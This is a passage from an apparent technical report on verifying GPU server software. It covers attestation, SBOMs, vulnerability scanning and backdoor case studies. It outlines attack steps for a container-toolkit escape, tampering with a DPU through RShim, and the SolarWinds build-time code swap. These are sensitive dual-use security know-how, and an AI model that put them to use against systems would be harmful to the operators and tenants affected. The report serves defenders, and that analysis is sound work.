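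The design makes sense for the GPU, which can measure code it receives but cannot check what the main processor runs, but the gap is still serious. Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver and the GPU negotiate a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys that protect data travelling between them. A malicious driver could leak those keys, or copy the data before encrypting it, while the GPU kept producing valid reports.

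The components in an SBOM for the NVIDIA driver package need different kinds of evidence. GPU attestation can provide some evidence about the GSP firmware, but evidence about the kernel modules and libraries such as libcuda has to come from the host or the virtual machine.

### Covering the kernel driver

Secure boot on the host is one safeguard. The boot firmware checks the signature of the boot loader, the boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel loads only modules with an accepted signature. Google Cloud recommends secure boot for customers who rent H100s in confidential virtual machines, which the processor encrypts to keep the cloud operator out. On those machines, it allows only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution, so the developer's modified module should not have loaded.

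A signature shows who approved a module but not which release it is, so an old driver with known flaws could pass in place of the release the SBOM lists. A buyer who compiles NVIDIA's open kernel modules from source, to be sure what they contain, also has to sign them and get the machine to accept the signing key. Otherwise this form of secure boot rejects them.

The other safeguard is to measure the virtual machine. On processors with Intel's TDX technology, the hardware records a measurement of the virtual machine's first firmware. Measurements of the later boot stages go into further registers, and the processor can sign all of these measurements in a report. Google Cloud notes that users can add measurements of their own programs to one of these registers.

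What these measurements include depends on the set-up. The forum reply says that the GPU firmware files are part of the virtual machine's image and "presumably" part of its measurement. That word is worth taking seriously. A boot measurement often covers the firmware, the kernel, a small start-up image and the kernel's settings, but not the main disk, and the NVIDIA modules may well be on that disk. The developer who had loaded the modified module suggested two Linux features that could extend the coverage:

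- **dm-verity** checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. If the boot measurement covers the top hash, it effectively covers every file on the disk.
- **IMA** (Integrity Measurement Architecture) hashes files as the system loads them and keeps a log. A verifier can look in the log for the hash of the NVIDIA module.

IMA fits an SBOM better because it produces a hash for each file. If the SBOM lists kernel module hashes computed with the same algorithm, a verifier can compare the two sets directly.

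Google Cloud's virtual machines have a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records boot measurements in many computers. By convention, a TPM's first register covers the boot firmware. On Google's machines, however, it does not cover the whole firmware file, so the register and an SBOM's hash for the boot firmware are not comparable. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* attributes the partial coverage to stability.

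NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* shows how an operator can enforce these checks. Its example is a Dell server with AMD processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The NVIDIA driver exists only inside the confidential virtual machine, which has no remote login and no administrator's command line. The operator must register the hash of the virtual machine's image before the key service releases any production keys. If those keys are needed to decrypt a model's weights, a machine with an unapproved driver can't decrypt them.

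On a server without confidential virtual machines, the buyer needs a physical TPM and IMA to get similar evidence. NVIDIA publishes reference values for the TPMs in some of its systems, but its *TPM Reference Measurements* covers only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. The buyer would have to establish the others, probably including the reference value for a locally installed driver.

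### The mismatch at index 9

Attestation also sometimes fails when nobody outside the maker can say why. lripoll96 (2026) described such a case on an H100 in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, an issue on the GitHub page for NVIDIA's attestation tools.

| Date (2026) | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | The virtual machine rebooted | Mismatch at index 9; a full stop and start cleared it |
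| 1 March | The virtual machine started from a full stop | Pass |
| 2 March | The virtual machine rebooted automatically | Mismatch at index 9 |

All the other checks passed. The report's signature was valid, the nonce matched, the certificates were good, and both manifests had valid signatures and the right versions. The GPU reported the same wrong value both times, and further reboots didn't help.

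lripoll96 asked what index 9 measures. The output labels it only "Firmware", the manifest gives it a generic name, and the issue has no reply. Google Cloud now lists the mismatch as a known issue, says that it and NVIDIA are working on a fix, and recommends a full stop and restart.

The valid signature shows that the mismatch came from the GPU and that nobody altered the report in transit. The mismatch shows that one measured item was not in a state that NVIDIA's manifest allows, but it does not identify the item or show that anyone tampered with it. lripoll96 inferred from the repeated value that the cause was not random corruption. That seems right, but altered firmware would also give the same value every time. Google's acknowledgement is much better evidence of an innocent cause.

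The workaround's full stop releases the hardware, so the virtual machine may restart on a different GPU. A pass after the restart would then provide no evidence about the GPU that failed. The attestation result includes a device identifier, and a customer who saves it from both runs can tell whether the GPU changed.

A legitimate repair can also cause attestation to fail. NVIDIA can permanently switch off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, so that customers need not return them. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than release 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values. NVIDIA lists five driver versions that may fail attestation for this reason and tells customers to upgrade. It says these failures do not indicate a security breach.

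NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide gives stricter general advice. It says a mismatch may come from wrong settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. It advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if the problem persists. The Google Cloud customer could not follow all of this advice because Google does not let customers reset the GPU from inside the virtual machine.

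Repeated false alarms are a security problem too. An operator who learns that index 9 fails after every reboot will probably write a script that restarts the machine and moves on, and the script would do the same after a real compromise at that index. A safer response would be to withhold keys and sensitive work until the machine passes, save each failed report, and press the maker to explain the index. NVIDIA can publish such explanations, as it does in the documentation for its network cards.

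The February and March reports also don't show whether the GPU's secure boot and debug features were on. NVIDIA's results include a field for each, but both were empty, which lripoll96 describes as a known issue at NVIDIA. A buyer who requires "debug off" should confirm that the field has a value, because a check that looks only for "debug on" could pass an empty field.

### Three values for one firmware file

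Suppose that everything passes, and a buyer has an SBOM from NVIDIA for driver 595.80 that gives a hash for the GSP firmware file. The values below and the choice of index 12 are invented.

| Value | Where it comes from | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | NVIDIA's SBOM | GSP firmware, SHA-256: 71c4… |
| Reference value | NVIDIA's driver manifest | Measurement_12, SHA-384: 9e02… |
| Measurement | The GPU's signed report | Index 12, SHA-384: 9e02… |

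The buyer hashes the firmware file on the server's disk and gets 71c4…, so the file is the one in the SBOM. The GPU then reports 9e02… at index 12, which matches the manifest. Together, these checks do not prove that the GPU is running the file in the SBOM.

But neither check compared 71c4… with 9e02…, and comparing them would be pointless, because SHA-256 and SHA-384 are different algorithms that give different values for the same file. The buyer could hash the file again with SHA-384 and get, say, 3b5d…. That doesn't match 9e02… either, and there are several possible reasons:

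- The GPU may hash only part of the file, for example the code without its header.
- The GPU may combine several items into one measurement.
- Index 12 may describe something else entirely.
- The GPU may be running a different file.

The first three are harmless, but the last is what the buyer wants to rule out, and nothing in the manifest distinguishes them. The developer with the modified module asked on the forum whether the measurements could be reproduced without querying the GPU, and the reply did not offer a way.

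The two checks could both pass on different files. Linux servers often keep a second copy of some firmware in the small image that starts the system. Suppose this copy came from an earlier build that NVIDIA had also labelled 595.80, and the manifest allowed the measurements of both builds. The buyer would hash the copy on the main disk while the GPU ran the other one. If the builds contained different versions of Mbed TLS, the SBOM would give the wrong version for the running code. This case is hypothetical, but the buyer has no technical way to rule it out.

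The SBOM connects to the manifest through the version number, 595.80, which appears in both. The buyer relies on NVIDIA to use that number for the same bytes each time. Trusting NVIDIA to do so is reasonable, but it provides weaker evidence than matching hashes would.

NVIDIA could link the measurements to the listed files with fairly little work. The manifest could name the file each measurement comes from and state which bytes the GPU hashes, so a buyer could compute the reference value from the file. Or the SBOM could list the reference value as an additional hash of the GSP firmware. Either way, the maker's signature would cover the link.

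A single document could also list the software and give its reference measurements. *Reference Integrity Measurement Extension for Concise Software Identities* (Birkholz, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding reference measurements to CoSWID tags, the compact records that coreboot uses for its SBOM. The draft expired in July 2021. NVIDIA's GPU manifests already use SWID, the older, larger format on which CoSWID is based. The two kinds of list therefore have related formats, but nothing links them.

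*Traceable Firmware Bill of Materials Overview* (Nelson, Yao and Zimmer) describes measuring firmware component by component and using the measurements as evidence for the bill of materials. This suits boot firmware because it has many separate modules, but it would be less useful for Mbed TLS, which has no file of its own inside the GSP firmware.

The link is closer to complete for network cards. NVIDIA publishes the ConnectX-7 manifest beside the firmware image on its download page, and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists the boot stage that each hash corresponds to. A buyer still lacks a statement of which bytes in the image belong to each stage. With that, the buyer could start from the file in an SBOM and work out the value that the card should report.

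A buyer who builds the virtual machine's image can generate an SBOM from it, hash the same image and register that hash with the key service as the reference value. The buyer then knows that the SBOM and the hash describe the same file. This covers the kernel modules, libcuda and the frameworks, which are a large part of the stack, but not the GPU's own firmware.

Outside reviews, like SBOMs, don't by themselves show which firmware a device is running. Microsoft presents S.A.F.E. reviews as a complement to attestation because they give customers a reason to trust the firmware behind a measurement. This works only if the customer can connect the hash in the short-form report to the value that the device reports.

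### The DPU after the host is reinstalled

Reinstalling a server is a common way to return it to a known state. It replaces the software on the server's disks, and a buyer could then compare the new installation with the SBOM. However, it does not replace the firmware in the flash memory of the GPUs, the BMC or the network cards, or the DPU's own operating system.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) explains why this matters for rented machines. Cloud providers use BlueField DPUs to keep their customers' networks apart, and the firewall rules run on the card's Arm cores. In the default mode, the card trusts the host's administrator. On a rented bare-metal server, that administrator is often the customer, so the provider has given the customer control of the firewall meant to contain them.

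The way in is a link called RShim, which connects the host to the DPU's Arm cores. In the default mode, an administrator on the host can use it to install a complete new system on the DPU, and NVIDIA documents this as a normal procedure. A malicious customer could do the following:

1. Rent a server and log in as its administrator.
2. Use RShim to install an altered system on the DPU.
3. Return the server.
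4. Wait while the provider reinstalls the host and rents the server to someone else.

The next customer would get a clean host with an SBOM that matches every file on its disk, but the altered DPU would still handle that customer's network traffic. When Nanos and colleagues tested GPU cloud providers, they found the link open on at least one host.

Attestation would catch some versions of this attack. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how an administrator can request signed measurements through the DPU's own BMC, without involving the host. One set of measurements covers the Arm and network parts of the card, and another covers the DPU's BMC. If the attacker replaced the firmware on any of these parts, that part's measurement should change.

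The BlueField-3 manifest has a reference value for "ARM Firmware", but NVIDIA's list of measurements has no entry for the Linux system that this firmware starts on the Arm cores. An attacker who changed only a program or a firewall rule in Linux could therefore pass attestation. Secure boot on the DPU might block an altered kernel, but it would not necessarily detect an altered configuration file.

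Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers restrict the host's access to the DPU and reinstall the DPU's system and firmware between customers. NVIDIA offers a zero-trust mode that disables RShim and prevents the host from managing the card. A customer can partly check this from the host, where an open RShim link normally appears as /dev/rshim0. If the device is absent, the customer still doesn't know what a previous customer did before the provider closed the link. The provider has to show that it reinstalled the DPU after the last customer left, and which image it used, so that the new customer can compare that image with the DPU's own SBOM.

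## What does an SBOM say about known vulnerabilities?

A buyer who knows which software a machine runs can use its SBOM to look for known flaws. A vulnerability scanner searches databases for CVEs that affect each listed component. The result depends on the databases as much as on the SBOM, as a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit illustrates.

To give a container access to the GPU, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks on the host. They run with high privileges before the container starts. Nanos and colleagues explain how an attacker can exploit this through CVE-2025-23266:

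1. The attacker builds a container image with a malicious library in it, and sets a variable that makes programs load that library when they start.
2. The host prepares to start the container, and the toolkit runs its hook.
3. The hook inherits the variable from the image and loads the library.
4. The attacker's code runs on the host, outside the container, with an administrator's rights.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 by preventing such variables from reaching the hook. It published the CVE on 17 July 2025 with a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

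An operator with a correct inventory of its hosts could have searched for the toolkit that day and found every machine with version 1.17.7 or older. SBOMs for the containers would not have helped, because the toolkit is installed on the host.

### How a scanner matches a component to a CVE

Scanners rely mainly on CPEs and package URLs, the two kinds of identifier in 3mdeb's SBOM. For the toolkit, a CPE would combine "nvidia", "nvidia_container_toolkit" and "1.17.7", and a package URL would point to a Go-language package from NVIDIA's GitHub account.

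The scanner looks for vulnerability records that match the component's identifier, then checks whether the component's version falls in the affected range. If it finds no record, it reports nothing, and the operator sees the same result as for a component with no known flaws.

The toolkit flaw shows how much depends on the identifier. Each row below describes the same program, version 1.17.7.

| Identifier in the SBOM | Database | Result for CVE-2025-23266 |
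|---|---|---|
| Go package URL | OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages | Match, with 1.17.8 as the fixed version |
| Debian package URL | Debian's security tracker | No match |
| CPE | US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | No match |
| "Generic" package URL | Any | No match unless the database uses the same string |
| Go package URL without a version | OSV | The scanner cannot tell whether the flaw applies |

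OSV's *GHSA-vmg3-7v43-9g23* (2025) gives the Go package URL and a machine-readable version range. Debian's *CVE-2025-23266* has only the note "NOT-FOR-US", which Debian uses for software it does not distribute. In the NVD, the database run by the US standards agency NIST, *CVE-2025-23266 Detail* (2025) has no list of affected products for a CPE to match.

An earlier flaw in the toolkit does have such a list. *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives a CPE for the toolkit and marks versions before 1.17.4 as vulnerable. A scanner that used only CPEs would correctly report that version 1.17.7 does not have that flaw, which was published in February 2025, but would miss the one published in July. The operator would have good reason to think that the scanner covered the toolkit.

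Such gaps will probably become more common. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to add details such as product lists to every CVE. It now does this only for CVEs that meet its priority criteria, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It added details to a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025 but still could not clear its backlog. It has moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

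The CVE record itself is not much help to a scanner because NVIDIA entered the affected versions as a sentence instead of a numerical range, as shown in GCVE (2025), a public copy of the record with added data. The sentence covers all versions up to 1.17.7 and ends "(CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5)". CDI, the Container Device Interface, is one way the toolkit can connect a GPU to a container. The note in parentheses could mean that versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in CDI mode, or that CDI mode is vulnerable only in those versions.

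The databases also disagree about the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster. The *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* from AhnLab, a Korean security company, lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version, and NVIDIA's CVE record is consistent with that, but OSV lists 25.3.2. One scanner could therefore flag a cluster running 25.3.1 while another does not.

Scan results also depend on timing. GitHub, which supplied OSV's entry, did not review it until 30 September 2025, about eleven weeks after NVIDIA disclosed the flaw. A scanner that used only reviewed entries would presumably have missed the flaw until then.

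Some scanners avoid the identifier problem by inspecting the machine. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* describes a check that looks up the installed toolkit's version and flags anything older than 1.17.8. This works even if the SBOM has a poor identifier, but someone has to write a check for each product.

### NVIDIA's scanning order

NVIDIA combines several databases when it scans its own container images. According to NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response*, it uses them in this order:

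1. For packages that do not belong to the operating system, such as Python libraries, it uses GitHub's advisories.
2. For operating system packages, it uses the security feed of the Linux distribution in the image, such as Ubuntu's.
3. For packages that neither source matches, it uses the NVD.

The order reduces false alarms because a distribution often fixes a flaw without adopting the library's newer version number. Ubuntu's feed reflects these fixes, while comparing version numbers alone would still report the flaw.

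Suppose a Debian-based image contained toolkit 1.17.7. If the scanner recognised it as a Go program, the first step would find CVE-2025-23266. If the scanner identified it only as a Debian package, the second step would find nothing in Debian's feed, and the third would find no product list in the NVD. NVIDIA would be unlikely to overlook a flaw in its own toolkit, but a flaw in another company's component could be missed if its vulnerability data had the same gaps.

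NVIDIA scans images during development, before publication and continuously afterwards. It does not allow critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in an image at publication. This is best read as a rule about the vulnerabilities the scanner finds.

### When NVIDIA issues a VEX document

A scan can also report flaws that do not matter, and suppliers use VEX documents to explain why. NVIDIA gives three reasons for issuing one. The last column lists evidence a buyer could request.

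| NVIDIA's ground | What the customer may see | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA or Canonical has patched the component | The scanner still reports it as vulnerable | The patch, or the exact package revision that contains it |
| Mitigating circumstances prevent exploitation | The vulnerable code is present | The settings or missing functions that block the attack |
| The finding is a false positive | The scanner has matched the wrong component or version | The component's real identity, with a file hash |

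All three grounds are reasons for the customer to take no action on a finding. None covers a flaw that affects the container and has no fix yet. For that case, NVIDIA describes an exception process with documentation, which a buyer should ask to see.

A VEX document still relies on the supplier's own assessment. The supplier is usually best placed to judge whether a vulnerability affects its product, since it has the source code. But it also has a reason to prefer "not affected", because that status spares it an urgent release.

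Red Hat's treatment of the toolkit flaw shows what a reasoned statement looks like. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266*, the company's AI operating system, RHEL AI, is not affected for these reasons:

- It uses the toolkit in CDI mode.
- Its toolkit is newer than version 1.17.5.
- It does not rely on the faulty hook.

An SBOM could confirm only the toolkit's version. The other two facts concern settings, and a customer could make the statement false by changing them, without installing anything. The first two reasons also depend on reading NVIDIA's ambiguous bracketed note to mean that CDI mode is safe from version 1.17.5 onward. The third reason would hold on either reading, so a careful customer would check whether the hook is active on its own machines.

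Without Red Hat's VEX statement, Tenable's check would flag RHEL AI with toolkit 1.17.7 as critical. The statement would allow the customer to postpone the update. For this flaw alone, GCVE counts 42 entries in Red Hat's VEX data with the status "fixed" and 17 with "not affected".

### What was still running in 2026

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU cloud providers, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Most of their software checks compared installed versions with the minimum safe versions in public security bulletins.

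About a year after NVIDIA released the fix, Nanos and colleagues could still exploit CVE-2025-23266 at multiple providers. Their harmless test image escaped its container and gained administrator rights on the underlying virtual machine. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, which still separated them from other customers. If a provider separates customers only by containers, the same flaw could expose every customer on the server.

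They also found outdated software elsewhere in the stack:

- Microsoft's Azure, which they give a high "Gold" rating, had an NVIDIA driver below the minimum version in the environments they tested.
- An unnamed provider with a low "Bronze" rating had outdated versions of CUDA, Docker, runc (the program that starts containers) and the firmware for ConnectX network cards.
- On a third provider's shared cluster, the installed software was more than two years out of date, including the GPU Operator.

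The Bronze provider ran Docker 29.1.3, although version 29.5.1 fixed CVE-2026-41567. That flaw can let a malicious container run code as the host's administrator when someone copies files with Docker's copy command.

These are individual cases and do not establish a failure rate for the industry, but they suggest that missing component lists were not the main problem. The versions were easy to read and the fixes were public, but the providers had not installed them. Only a handful of providers had an automated way to follow security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. An SBOM would have helped them only if someone had searched it and acted on the result.

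### Misconfigurations that no SBOM records

Many of the worst problems in these tests involved settings. Even with a perfect SBOM and fully updated software, a provider could have made every one of these mistakes:

- **Open management networks.** Some providers left the network for their servers' BMCs open to customers.
- **Weak separation on InfiniBand.** InfiniBand is a fast network that connects GPU servers. It uses partition keys to control which machines can see each other. One provider had created a separate partition for its customer but left the default one active, and the testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints.
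- **An overpowered access token.** A monitoring dashboard displayed only one customer's data, but its token could read every customer's. The others included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.
- **Exposed cluster controls.** One provider put a control service for each server on a public internet address and failed to block network traffic between customers by default.

The last provider was also the one with software more than two years old. Together, the old versions and bad settings gave the testers three possible ways to run code in another customer's environment. They built an attack using one of them in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. An SBOM could have revealed the old software, but only an inspection of the cluster would have revealed the missing network rules.

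Another InfiniBand cluster had unsafe and broken settings. The testers' four servers could not reach each other in a standard test, but the testers could discover 80 machines on the network. A DPU's mode, which determines whether a customer can alter the card, is a similar setting.

### Flaws in the vendor's own code

Searching an SBOM for known vulnerabilities works best for components that many products share, such as zlib. But a GPU driver consists largely of code that the GPU maker wrote for that driver alone. This code has no separate library name, so the only search terms the SBOM provides for it are the driver's name and version.

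For example, to check for CVE-2024-0150, the memory flaw in NVIDIA's display driver mentioned earlier, an operator has to compare its driver version with the repaired release in the same branch. Each branch gets its own fix, so an R550 driver can have a higher version number than the repaired R535 driver and still be vulnerable.

For such a flaw, a detailed SBOM is no more useful than a spreadsheet of driver versions. The extra detail helps identify known vulnerabilities in the driver's third-party code if the SBOM includes version numbers. NVIDIA's acknowledgements omit these for libcurl and most other libraries.

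Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity. Attackers can now read about most new curl flaws as soon as the developers do, while a driver customer may still be waiting for NVIDIA to say which version of curl the driver uses.

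Severity scores for closed code also depend heavily on the maker. The usual scoring system, CVSS, combines eight ratings, such as whether an attacker needs an account. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 05/21/2026* (2026) compares NVIDIA's ratings for 40 CVEs with those of NIST's analysts, who agreed on 239 of 320, or 74.7%.

For CVE-2026-24142, NVIDIA and NIST agreed on only two of the eight scoring metrics. NVIDIA described an attack from the same machine with limited damage, while NIST described a network attack with severe damage. NIST's analysts often chose the worse value because they lacked the information to justify a milder one. NVIDIA knows its products better and may well be right, but outsiders have little to check its ratings against. Since April 2026, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score to CVEs that already have one.

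### A BMC flaw and the names in the SBOM

In March 2025, AMI published a security advisory on CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in its MegaRAC SPx firmware for BMCs. An attacker could bypass the login through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely, and take control of the BMC. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium, the security firm that discovered it, confirmed it in HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight GPUs. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

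This flaw is hard to match to a server because server makers give the images they build from AMI's code their own version numbers. If the SBOM for a server's BMC lists only the finished image, under the server maker's name and version, a search for "MegaRAC" will find nothing. The SBOM also needs an entry for AMI's code with AMI's version.

Even then, the SBOM does not show how exposed the server is. A vulnerable BMC on a closed management network can wait until the next maintenance window to be patched, but any customer might be able to reach it if it is on one of the open management networks that Nanos and colleagues found.

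### Rowhammer on a GPU

Some vulnerabilities are in hardware rather than software. Computer memory stores each bit as an electrical charge, in rows packed closely together. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so rapidly that it changes bits in a neighbouring row, which it may not have permission to access.

In 2025, *GPUHammer*, by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, demonstrated this by producing eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Flipping a single bit in an AI model's weights could reduce the model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

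No software component contains this weakness, so an SBOM has nowhere to list it. The attack would work even if the driver and firmware were current, genuine and free of known flaws. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which can repair single flipped bits but reduces speed and capacity. This is another setting that a buyer has to check on the machine.

### More CVEs, few of them exploited

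The number of flaws to check has grown quickly. Cornelißen reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 according to another tracker. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports a similar jump in Microsoft's monthly security release, from an average of about 100 advisories before June 2026 to 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

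Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck had evidence that 1,363 of the year's CVEs had been exploited, about 1.4%, a share that has stayed roughly stable. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that attackers had exploited three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws and one of the 1,415 in October.

A stable share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found slower growth in CISA's catalogue, where additions rose by 37% while published CVEs rose by 105%. Additions therefore fell by about a third relative to new CVEs. VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue, which may explain the difference.

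Operators also have less time to respond. The median delay between a CVE's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck.

### How much of the increase comes from AI?

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

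Nanos and colleagues were more doubtful in August 2026. They counted CVEs per quarter for the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and did not see the increase they had expected from AI. Results for the Linux kernel were mixed and not statistically significant. They did find a significant rise among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, compared with other organisations. But they ran many tests, so an occasional significant result was likely by chance, and members also had a publicity motive to report many fixes.

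An analysis of NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole found a clear rise in the number of CVEs. The simplest explanation it offers is that these libraries change faster and have more users than before. Developers who write code with AI might also be adding new bugs.

The autumn figures make part of this scepticism out of date. The total number of CVEs doubled in a year, and Microsoft's monthly count has risen more than tenfold since spring, which is hard to explain without AI. It is still unclear whether AI explains the increase for GPU software, because rapid development would also produce more CVEs. The cause matters to a buyer forecasting future CVEs, because Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, whereas CVEs from rapid development would continue for as long as the development does.

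### A triage example

Triage means deciding which flaws to fix first. Suppose an operator has 500 GPU servers, and a search of their SBOMs returns 2,000 different CVEs. The fleet and these numbers are hypothetical, but the exploited share comes from VulnCheck.

The operator first reads the suppliers' VEX documents and accepts the evidence for 800 of the CVEs, which leaves 1,200. If attackers exploit these at the general rate, about 17 will matter:

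1,200 × 0.014 ≈ 17

An operator who fixed the vulnerabilities in random order would make about 71 fixes for each one that stopped a real attack (1 ÷ 0.014). The 1.4% is an average across all software, so the rate for this fleet could be quite different.

The operator can identify the urgent vulnerabilities using four questions from a directive that CISA issued to US federal agencies in June 2026. The answers determine how quickly an agency must act, and Cornelißen suggests that other organisations use the questions too. The table applies the questions to the toolkit flaw and the BMC flaw.

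| Question | Toolkit flaw (CVE-2025-23266) | BMC flaw (CVE-2024-54085) |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers reach the system from the internet? | In effect yes, if customers can run their own images | Only if the management network is open |
| Is it in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws? | CISA's assessment recorded no exploitation | Yes |
| Can attackers automate the whole attack? | No, according to CISA | Probably, since it requires no login |
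| How much control does the attacker gain? | Full | Full |

The BMC flaw is the most urgent one for any server whose management network is open. The toolkit flaw looks less urgent, with no recorded exploitation and no automation. EPSS, a statistical forecast of the chance of exploitation within 30 days, gave it 3.3% in October 2026. That is low, but higher than the score for about 88% of CVEs.

These general ratings understate the risk to a GPU cloud. CISA recorded its assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after publication, and Nanos and colleagues have since used a working exploit on commercial machines. The attacker also needs to be able to start a container, which is a serious obstacle in most companies, but GPU clouds sell that ability to their customers.

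The operator therefore goes back to its inventory and finds that 60 of the 500 servers have toolkit 1.17.7 or older. On 45 of them, only the operator's staff can start containers, and they use images they have built themselves. The other 15 run images that customers supply, so the operator updates those servers first and moves their customers to patched servers in the meantime. The operator can identify the 60 servers from the SBOMs, but it needs its own records of who uses each machine to find the 15.

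## Can an SBOM show that there is no backdoor?

An SBOM cannot show that software has no backdoor, which is a hidden way past a system's normal access controls. It lists the software's components but does not describe what they do.

Suppose NVIDIA supplied a complete SBOM for its GSP firmware, listing its own code and each outside library, including Mbed TLS. A programmer at the company then adds ten lines to NVIDIA's code that make the firmware obey a secret command. The next SBOM has a new version number and a new hash but no new component, because the ten lines are part of a component already listed. A customer would see the same changes after a routine bug fix.

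Testing the firmware from outside would not rule out a backdoor either. If the command worked only with a secret 128-bit number, trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

An SBOM could expose malicious code that arrives as a separate component, such as an unrequested remote-access program. But an attacker has no reason to list that component, so the buyer would probably have to find it through binary analysis.

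### SolarWinds: code added during the build

SolarWinds makes Orion, a set of network management tools used by many large companies and much of the US government. Attackers first broke into its development environment on 4 September 2019, according to the company's account in Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion. The public learned of the attack in December 2020.

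CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the tool that the attackers left on the build system. Combined with the summaries in SecurityWeek and Cybersecurity Dive, it gives this sequence:

1. Sunspot checked every second for MsBuild.exe, a Microsoft program that runs software builds.
2. When it found the program running, it checked whether the product was Orion.
3. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor called Sunburst.
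4. The build continued as usual. Sunspot had safeguards to keep it from failing, since an error might have alerted the developers.
5. When the build ended, Sunspot put the original file back and deleted its temporary copy.

SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it. A developer who opened the source folder the next morning would have found the correct file.

An SBOM made from that folder would have been the same with or without the attack. One made after the build would have recorded the backdoored file's hash as the genuine value. A tool running during the build might have caught the swap, but only if it hashed each source file as the compiler read it and someone compared those hashes with hashes of the files in the repository. CISA's fields do not include hashes of source files.

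An inventory became useful after the disclosure, when a customer with good records could quickly find the servers running an affected release. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one, but SecurityWeek reports that the attackers chose only a few hundred of them for further malware. To learn whether it was among those few hundred, a customer had to examine its network traffic and the machines themselves.

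### XZ Utils: code inside a listed component

XZ Utils is an open-source compression package that most Linux distributions include. In March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Freund traced the delay to a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the package. An account under the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years, become a maintainer and published both releases.

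The attacker hid the backdoor's code in files that looked like test data for the compression program. A script in the release archive extracted the code during the build and added it to the library liblzma. The script was missing from the project's public repository, so someone who read only the repository would not have seen how the code got into the library.

The attack required the remote login program, sshd, to load liblzma, which it does not normally need. Some distributions had modified sshd to load a system library that in turn loaded liblzma. On those systems, someone with the attacker's private key could run commands before logging in.

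An accurate SBOM would have listed XZ Utils 5.6.1 with the right maintainers, licence and hash. A vulnerability scan would have found nothing, because the backdoor had no CVE until Freund reported it. The signature on the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor either, because the attacker was allowed to publish releases.

Once the CVE existed, operators could find the affected releases by searching for two version numbers. An SBOM that listed indirect dependencies could also show whether sshd loaded liblzma, which made an installation dangerous rather than mostly harmless. But two machines could both have version 5.6.1 and only one have the backdoor, because the script added it only when it detected certain kinds of package build.

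### The certificates stolen from NVIDIA

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and began publishing stolen files. The files included two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but criminals still used them to sign malware. This worked because Windows accepted some drivers signed with expired certificates so that older hardware would keep working.

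A file signed this way carried a mathematically valid NVIDIA signature, although NVIDIA had never approved it. An SBOM with file hashes could have helped. A buyer who had obtained the SBOM directly from NVIDIA could have looked up the suspicious driver's hash and found that no listed release contained it.

This defence fails if the thief also has the key that signs the SBOM and can deliver a forged SBOM with the forged driver. Signing software and SBOMs with separate keys would make that harder.

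The published certificates were for Windows software, not for GPU firmware. Stealing a firmware signing key would be much more serious, because a GPU checks signatures to determine which firmware to start. Attestation could still reveal the forged firmware if its measurement were missing from NVIDIA's manifest, unless the thief could also sign manifests.

### The dispute over the H20

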